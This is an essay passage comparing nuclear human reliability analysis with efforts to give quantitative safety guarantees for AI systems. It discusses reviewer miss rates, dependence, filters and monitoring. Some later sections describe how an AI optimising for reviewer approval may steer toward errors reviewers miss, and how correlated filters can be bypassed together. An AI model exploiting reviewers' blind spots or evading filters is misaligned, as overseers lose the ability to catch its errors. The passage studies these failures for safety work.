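Screening values can mislead if they stay in the final model. In the original pipe-break example, raising the HEP from 0.01 to 0.1 makes operator error account for 99 per cent of the core damage frequency. Halving the pump's failure probability would appear to reduce that frequency by only about 0.45 per cent, instead of 4.5 per cent. The NRC therefore wants detailed estimates for every human error that contributes significantly to the risk.

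Analysts may also leave some errors made before an accident out of the PRA, for example if an automatic signal would return the equipment to its correct position, or if a second person independently checks the equipment against a written list. The exemption for checked equipment is lenient if the check is less independent than it looks. But the NRC does not allow analysts to omit errors that could disable several pieces of duplicate equipment at once, and those errors tend to matter most.

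### Minimum values for several errors together

Multiplying several small HEPs can give an implausibly low probability. NRC staff suggest that the joint probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not be below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. They suggest this limit because it is hard to rule out that the errors are linked in ways that analysts do not usually model.

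This minimum also helps to keep important sequences in the calculation. PRA software drops any sequence with a frequency below a cut-off, which might be one in a trillion per year. Suppose that a disturbance occurs once in 100 years and damages the core only if the crew makes four errors, each with an HEP of 0.003:

| Treatment of the four errors | Joint probability | Core damage per million years |
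|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000000000081 | 0.00000081 (dropped) |
| Suggested minimum | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| High dependence of each error on the one before | 0.00038 | 3.8 |

If the analyst treats the errors as independent, the software discards a sequence that could by itself exceed the NRC's lowest limit for a change. The minimum keeps the sequence in the model, but the sequence's modeled frequency is 38 times too low if dependence is high, so the analyst still has to assess the dependence.

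Analysts can find such combinations by running the model with very high HEPs and studying the errors that appear together. Setting every HEP to 1 would be the most thorough approach, but it may make a large model too big for the software to solve.

### Changing many estimates at once

The NRC expects owners to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. An alternative counts as reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the original assumption. The agency cites human performance modelling as one subject on which opinions may vary.

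One such test is to raise or lower all the HEPs together, which is realistic because many of THERP's values depend on the same standard estimate of 0.003. Tripling every HEP triples the frequency of a sequence with one human error but multiplies the frequency of a sequence with three by 27. The ranking of accident sequences can therefore change even though the ranking of individual errors stays the same.

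Shared estimates also affect the average result. Suppose two errors have HEPs from the same table entry. If the entry is wrong, it is wrong for both errors, so the software should draw one value from the entry's lognormal distribution and use it for both. Compared with drawing a separate value for each error, this multiplies the mean joint probability by exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the HEP's logarithm. The multiplier is about 1.6 for an error factor of 3 and about 7 for an error factor of 10.

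This effect is separate from dependence, because it comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the HEP and would exist even if neither error influenced the other. The NRC asks analysts to account for it or show that it does not matter to the decision.

Analysts cannot test some uncertainties by changing a number. The NRC acknowledges, for example, that they have no way to assess explicitly how an organisation's performance affects risk. When the PRA leaves out part of a plant's operation, the owner can sometimes avoid the gap by designing the change so that it does not affect that part.

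### Reviewing the analysis

If an owner follows the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) to show that its PRA is acceptable, the agency's staff do not have to review the whole model in depth. The NRC wants them to concentrate on the key assumptions and any problems peer reviewers found.

Reviewers of the human part of a PRA can use the good-practice guide and its 2006 companion, the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*. The companion compares ten methods and tools, including THERP, SPAR-H and ATHEANA, with the guide's practices. The NRC produced it in response to complaints that analysts treated human performance inconsistently and that different methods could give different results.

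A reviewer can use the comparison to question the choice of method. For example, a method that estimates errors only from the time available would not be enough for a decision that depends on what causes the errors. But the NRC did not intend the comparison as criteria for accepting or rejecting an analysis.

In a draft of the companion volume, the NRC team argued that specialists had concentrated on estimating probabilities and given too little attention to the rest of the analysis. They thought this imbalance had added as much uncertainty to PRA results as the differences between estimation methods.

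The NRC's good-practice guide recommends that analysts interview operators, visit the equipment and watch simulator exercises. This work might uncover details that the probability alone would not show, such as that one instruction in a procedure, like switching the pumps to recirculated water, requires the crew to operate many switches in a particular order. A peer reviewer can check whether the analyst did this work, but if nobody has measured how often crews fail, the reviewer cannot check whether the human error probability is accurate.

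### Do the numbers still have too much authority?

The best defence of this system is that an estimate only has to be accurate enough for the decision. If a change depends on one human action and the calculated increase in risk is a hundredth of the limit, a tenfold error in the HEP doesn't affect the decision. The NRC accepts a simple pessimistic calculation in such cases. Sometimes the analyst can set the HEP to 1 and still meet the limit, so there is no need to argue about its value.

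Rejecting PRA would not remove the uncertainty either. In *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making*, Cunningham, then a senior risk adviser at the NRC, describes fixed engineering requirements and probabilistic analysis as complementary. They handle uncertainty in different ways, and each has strengths and limits.

This defence is weaker when a result is close to a limit, as with the automatic valves. The owner prepares the analysis, knows the limit and benefits from a low HEP.

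The number matters even more when owners may approve certain changes themselves. The NRC then requires them to treat the limits as strict. If the result exceeds a limit, they cannot approve the change, though they may send it to the agency with more information. This prevents owners from excusing a bad result, but it also means that a favourable HEP can let an owner make a change without approval from NRC staff.

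Critics also doubt that the regulator is impartial. *Nuclear Risk Assessments and Regulatory Bias*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that regulators fill gaps in the data with "rosy forecasts" for the plants they oversee. Its evidence is that the NRC and the Japanese regulator drew different conclusions about the Fukushima reactors from essentially the same data, and the NRC did not regulate those reactors. Bias could explain the difference, but analysts can also disagree widely without it, as the teams in the IDHEAS test did.

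Monitoring should reveal some mistaken assumptions after the NRC approves a change, but the agency is reducing its inspections. On 25 March 2026 it voted for leaner oversight, citing 25 years of safe operation under the existing system. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), baseline inspection hours will fall by 38 per cent, counting changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections. A good safety record is evidence that the plants are well run, but it provides little evidence about the probability of rare errors. With fewer hours at each plant, inspectors may be less likely to notice when staff stop using a checklist that an HEP estimate depends on.

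## Can an AI safety guarantee rest on probabilities of human behaviour?

NRC staff can turn down a request even if its calculated risk is acceptable. A mathematical proof does not allow for that kind of judgment. If a proof about an AI system assumes that a reviewer catches 99 errors in 100, but the reviewer catches only 50, the reasoning is still valid but the guarantee does not hold for the real system.

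*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability. It argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that none are left. ChatGPT, for example, went through several months of evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

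### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

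For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather, the car's sensors and other road users. The specification would include traffic rules and a ban on causing injuries. If the world model leaves out children who run into the road, then however careful the proof is, the certificate does not cover them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine models from several levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

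They also give a formula for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is one conversation, and the model wrongly predicts what the user will do with the answer once in 10,000 conversations. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over 100 conversations, but only 37 per cent over 10,000.

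These are lower limits, because many wrong predictions would do no harm. But the formula assumes that ε stays the same whatever happened in earlier steps. That is doubtful for users who are learning what the system can do, though reasonable for a sensor that fails at random.

### Where people enter the model

| People | Example | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A doctor checking an AI diagnosis | How often they miss an error |
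| Users | A patient following AI advice | What they ask, and what they do with the answer |
| Bystanders | A pedestrian near a self-driving car | How they move, and how they react to the car |
| Attackers | Someone ordering DNA to make a pathogen | Whether they try, how often, and how well |

HRA is most useful for reviewers, whose work resembles that of the checkers in THERP. Its methods exclude deliberate harm, so it is of little use for attackers.

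A guarantee also depends on the error rates of the people who write and check the world model, even if the machine it covers never meets a human being. Suppose a model contains 1,000 separate assumptions, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and the auditors miss one mistake in ten. On average, one wrong assumption remains. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 63 per cent.

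The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to develop tools for this kind of guarantee. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

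### Can anyone model people well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to inspect, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving up some precision by using nondeterminism, where the model specifies a set of things a person might do without assigning a probability to each. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every item in the set. This requires working out what a reviewer could do, which is easier than estimating how often the reviewer misses an error.

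The critics think this is still too demanding. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that every serious threat from AI eventually involves complicated surroundings, including human bodies and minds. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, for example, a developer would need to know who will read it. The user might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot even tell which minds to model.

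Dickson also warns against mistaking a partial proof for a complete one. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain programming faults but did not cover the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

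Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". A developer with a proof must still persuade others that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

Ammann, also a co-author of the original framework, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that a model can be vague and still be right. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof. Similarly, a laboratory might be able to screen a virus without simulating a human body, by rejecting it if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

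This works for a virus because it must enter a cell to cause infection, and chemistry limits how it can do so. Misinformation has no comparable step that a developer could rule out. In reply, Ammann accepts much of this point and describes the framework as poorly suited to chatbots, and to any problem that depends on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large group.

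Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Defenders of HRA make much the same argument. It is a good one, but it is a better reason to write the assumptions down than to call the result a guarantee.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only the people a plan depends on, and can choose a plan that depends on predictable ones, while the developer has to be right about everyone who could affect the outcome. An accurate model inside an AI system is also of limited use to auditors who cannot read it.

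ARIA's programme has moved towards problems where human behaviour matters less. Ammann reports that it redirected £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, because AI was advancing faster than expected. The programme is also less hopeful than it was at the start about an international agreement to operate powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where a proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind holds whatever an attacker types. Possible later applications include robots that work around people and the triage of patients, where human behaviour would matter again.

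### AI risk estimates that put numbers on people

Other researchers accept that they cannot prove safety and try to estimate risk instead. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the methods used for reactors and spacecraft, but find that an important part does not carry over. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. Its behaviour also changes with further training, and it may fail in ways no one has listed.

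Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors for a range, such as an order of magnitude, rather than a single probability. Their formula multiplies three terms: the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The last two depend largely on people. If the capability certainly exists and an assessor puts each of the other terms between 0.01 and 0.1, the result is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

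In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break the problem into more parts. For cyberattacks, they calculate expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Increases in these factors compound, so if AI raised each of the four by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

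Their estimates come mostly from expert elicitation, for which they cite nuclear practice as a precedent. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. This is more structured than the informal pooling behind many of THERP's values, but here too, nobody can yet compare most of the answers with real frequencies.

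Nine cybersecurity specialists used this procedure for one kind of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 1. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is where a forecast would be most useful. In the paper's risk models, the best AI systems of the time raised the risk for seven of nine kinds of attack. The paper recommends against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

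#### Combining claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In a methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe attempts to attach probabilities to the claims in such arguments. One proposal is to estimate the total risk from misuse by combining evidence about attackers with evidence about a company's safeguards. They caution that confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim, and that simple calculations often assume the claims are independent.

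How much the second difficulty matters depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose the conclusion holds only if ten claims are all true, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 9.6 per cent. Dependence between them cannot raise that chance above 10 per cent, so assuming independence can understate the risk only slightly.

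The independence assumption does far more harm when an attack succeeds only if several safeguards all fail, as Le Bot pointed out for the defences in a nuclear plant. A wording that gets past one filter may get past the others too, especially if the company trained them on the same examples. Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several models together to detect malicious requests, and they explicitly state that the calculation depends on independence.

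#### What novices did in a laboratory

Measurement can replace some of this guesswork. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from three companies, with some safety filters switched off.

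Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, a gain of 15 percentage points, but the completion rate was slightly lower with AI.

The forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the work was, but the trial does not clearly show that they misjudged the effect of AI. Their prediction implies that AI makes success 2.25 times as likely. The trial had so few successes that its 95 per cent interval for that ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes their figure. An analyst could not have corrected the experts' estimates by lowering all of them, because growing cells turned out to be easier for novices than the experts had expected.

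A risk model would still need more than this result. Murray and colleagues describe other researchers' estimate of how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if a larger share of science undergraduates could make a dangerous virus. A trial like Hong's can supply a figure for the increase in that share, but it can't show how many people would try, because the participants were paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone.

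The trial also provides indirect evidence about how well people catch AI errors. In the DNA assembly task, the AI models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to order the right materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. But they set out to measure whether people finished the work, so their results don't give a probability that a reviewer misses an error.

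Murray and colleagues ran a more direct but very small test. They gave one specialist 12 probability estimates to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent. The researchers also invented the errors, and an AI system's own errors may be harder to spot.

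### A reviewer who checks an AI's work

Suppose an AI system makes a harmful error once in 1,000 uses, and a person reviews every output before anyone acts on it. Harmful errors get through once in 100,000 uses if the reviewer misses one error in 100, and once in 10,000 uses if the reviewer misses one in ten.

Both results assume that the errors the AI makes are no harder to notice than other errors. THERP's dependence formulas show how much this assumption matters:

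| Dependence between AI and reviewer | Harmful errors per million uses, reviewer misses 1 in 100 | Reviewer misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 100 |
| Low | 60 | 145 |
| Moderate | 151 | 229 |
| High | 505 | 550 |
| Complete | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With high dependence, the careful reviewer lets through about one harmful error per 2,000 uses, 50 times the rate in the original calculation. The careless reviewer does almost as well. Adding a second careful reviewer, highly dependent on the first, would only roughly halve the rate again, to one in 3,900.

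Swain and Guttmann designed these formulas for people working in the same plant, so the figures are only an illustration. The figure for high dependence is what the developer would get if half of the AI's harmful errors looked exactly like correct answers and the reviewer caught 99 per cent of the rest. That could happen if the reviewer relies on the AI's own explanation or consults the same mistaken source as the AI, or if errors that are hard for the AI to avoid are also hard for a person to see.

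A developer does not need a dependence formula if it measures the miss rate on errors that the AI actually makes, but it still needs one if researchers planted the errors.

The reviewer's miss rate may also depend on how good the AI is. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day would see a harmful error about once in 20 working days. Suppose the developer makes the AI ten times as reliable, so that the reviewer goes most of a year without seeing one. If the reviewer becomes less attentive and misses one error in ten instead of one in 100, the overall rate of harmful errors that get past review is still 1 in 100,000. A calculation that kept the old miss rate would wrongly show a tenfold gain in safety.

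### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Trained analysts disagree widely about the same reactor crew's chance of failure. Yet reactor operators' behaviour should be relatively easy to predict, because they hold licences, practise for emergencies on simulators and follow written procedures.

AI users vary far more. In Hong's trial, everyone with AI access had the same four hours of training, yet some barely used the models while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Forty per cent never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Heavy use was not a reliable sign of success either, at least in the one task with enough successes to check. An analyst could not tell from these results how to divide users into groups with different error rates.

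The machine changes too. A reactor's valves work in much the same way for decades, but the AI companies released two new models during the last 16 days of the trial. Measurements of how people work with one model may not apply to its successor. EDF's analysts had to re-examine their data after the company rewrote its procedures, and an AI developer might have to do the same several times a year.

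People also adjust their behaviour to the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. This change could invalidate a safety record from the first few years. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a robot similarly has to predict how people will respond to its own movements, because their reactions change with the path it takes.

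The most important difference is that an AI system can select what the person sees. A pump cannot do this, but an AI system that searches for plans its reviewer will approve may come close to looking for the errors the reviewer is least likely to notice, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a reviewer misses half of the errors in one unusual kind of plan, which makes up 1 per cent of the total, and one error in 200 in all the others. The average miss rate is about 1 in 100, but if the search settles on the unusual kind, the reviewer will miss one error in two.

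An accurate model of the reviewer may not be enough for a safety guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of research on models that AI systems use for planning, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. A model can be right about nearly every situation that has occurred but wrong about the few that a planner seeks out. The problem would be worse with the systems Ammann has in mind, which might be able to understand and exploit human psychology.

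#### What AI developers can measure

AI developers have far more data than human reliability researchers. Halden's researchers observed about 250 simulator runs in 16 years. A service used a million times a day, with a harmful error in one of every 1,000 uses, would produce about 1,000 harmful errors a day. A developer who knew which outputs were wrong could measure within hours how often reviewers missed them, separately for beginners and experts, and repeat the measurement after each release.

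The difficulty is knowing which outputs were wrong. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 errors, the developer needs a sample of about 300 errors, all of which the reviewer caught. Finding that many by random rechecking would mean checking about 300,000 outputs. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one full-time specialist. In programming and mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the rechecking, but then the developer has less need of a human reviewer.

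Collecting data about people also raises ethical problems that collecting data about pumps does not. The roadmap for world models lists constraints on predicting human behaviour, such as not profiling people based on bias, and says they severely limit the collection of large datasets. The evidence is therefore likely to be best for professionals whose employers already record their work, and worst for the public.

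Large numbers can also make total behaviour easier to predict. An electricity company can estimate total demand without knowing when a particular household will switch on its oven. Suppose a million households each have a 1 per cent chance of switching on an oven in a given minute. If they act independently, the expected number is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. This is why Ammann considers power grids a suitable application.

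But AI could weaken the independence that makes the total predictable, because if many households follow advice from the same AI system, their decisions will be correlated. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two households, the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 9,950, nearly as large as the average. An analyst who assumed independence would then be badly wrong about the grid, even with the correct probability for each household.

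The comparison with nuclear plants fits some uses of AI much better than others. A hospital where trained staff check one kind of output from a model that rarely changes is fairly similar to a nuclear control room, but a chatbot open to everyone has almost none of the features that made human reliability analysis possible.

### What can a developer do about the uncertainty?

Suppose a regulator allows the AI system from the earlier example to cause harm no more than once in 100,000 uses. The more doubtful the developer is about the reviewer, the more reliable the AI itself has to be:

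| Assumption about the reviewer | Highest miss rate allowed for | AI error rate required | Test uses needed without a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single estimate is right | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wide bounds | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wide bounds and high dependence | 0.55 | 1 in 55,000 | 165,000 |
| No credit for the reviewer | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

#### Wide bounds

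The second row takes an estimate of 0.01 and gives it an error factor of 10, as an analyst might for a poorly understood task. The developer then designs for the upper bound of 0.1. The reviewer still provides some benefit, but the AI system must be ten times as reliable as it would need to be if the developer designed for 0.01. A minimum value for the miss rate, like those nuclear analysts use, would have a similar effect.

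The bounds are only as reliable as the judgment behind them, and a developer, like a plant's owner, benefits from a low estimate. The bounds also omit any kind of behaviour the developer hasn't thought of.

#### No credit for human action

In the last row, the developer assumes that the reviewer misses everything. The guarantee then needs no estimate of human behaviour, and it remains valid if the reviewer becomes careless or the AI becomes persuasive. This assumption is less than twice as demanding as allowing for high dependence, so a developer who cannot rule out high dependence gains little by including the reviewer in the calculation.

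Many useful systems could not meet the standard. Showing that an AI's diagnoses are harmful less than once in 100,000 times would take 300,000 cases without a harmful diagnosis. The developer might have to abandon a system that works well under a doctor's supervision, which could leave patients worse off. If the calculation gives no credit for reviewers, employers might also stop paying for them, even though they still catch some errors.

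Giving no credit covers people only as a safeguard. It does not deal with people who cause harm themselves.

#### Worst-case assumptions

The cautious choice is to assume that bystanders and attackers will do the worst thing in some set of possible actions, as in the nondeterministic models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The guarantee then depends on how large that set is.

Consider a self-driving car passing a pedestrian who stands 1 metre from its path. Suppose the model allows the pedestrian to step out at any moment, at up to 2 metres per second, so the car has half a second's warning. The car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Ignoring its length and reaction time, it can always either pass or stop in time if its speed is no more than

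v = 2 × braking rate × warning time = 2 × 7 × 0.5 = 7 metres per second,

or about 25 kilometres per hour. If the model also allows the pedestrian to run at 4 metres per second, the limit falls to about 13 kilometres per hour. On a crowded street, a car with this guarantee would hold up the traffic. If the developer shrinks the set to exclude running, the car can go faster, but the guarantee no longer covers a child chasing a ball.

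Worst-case assumptions are easier to justify for attackers, because attackers can try again. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who makes 1,000 different, independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. The developer could estimate how many people would persist that long, as the cyber risk models do, or assume that someone will and look for a protection that works however often people try. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would hold whoever used the machine, but it would cover only those pathogens.

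#### Monitoring and updates

The remaining option is to use the best available estimate and check it continually. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events do not match the world model. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Shorter periods leave people less time to change their behaviour but require more frequent verification.

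Suppose the developer plants ten errors a day in the reviewer's work and raises an alarm if the reviewer misses at least three of the 50 planted over five days. If the reviewer's miss rate has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the chance of an alarm is 89 per cent. If the miss rate is still 1 in 100, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4 per cent. But at 1,000 uses a day, a reviewer who misses 1 in 10 would let through an average of 0.5 harmful errors during those five days. That may be acceptable if the harm is a mistake in an invoice, but not if it is the release of a pathogen.

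Planted errors also test only the kinds of mistake that the developer thought to plant. Records of real work omit the errors that nobody notices. If the reviewer misses half of the AI's harmful errors and nobody else notices them, the log will show only the other half. An AI that makes a harmful error once in 1,000 uses will then appear to make one once in 2,000, and the reviewer will appear to catch everything. Updating the world model from this log would increase confidence in both estimates without making them more accurate. To avoid this, someone other than the reviewer has to recheck a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer approved, and the developer has to keep paying for these checks even when they find nothing wrong.
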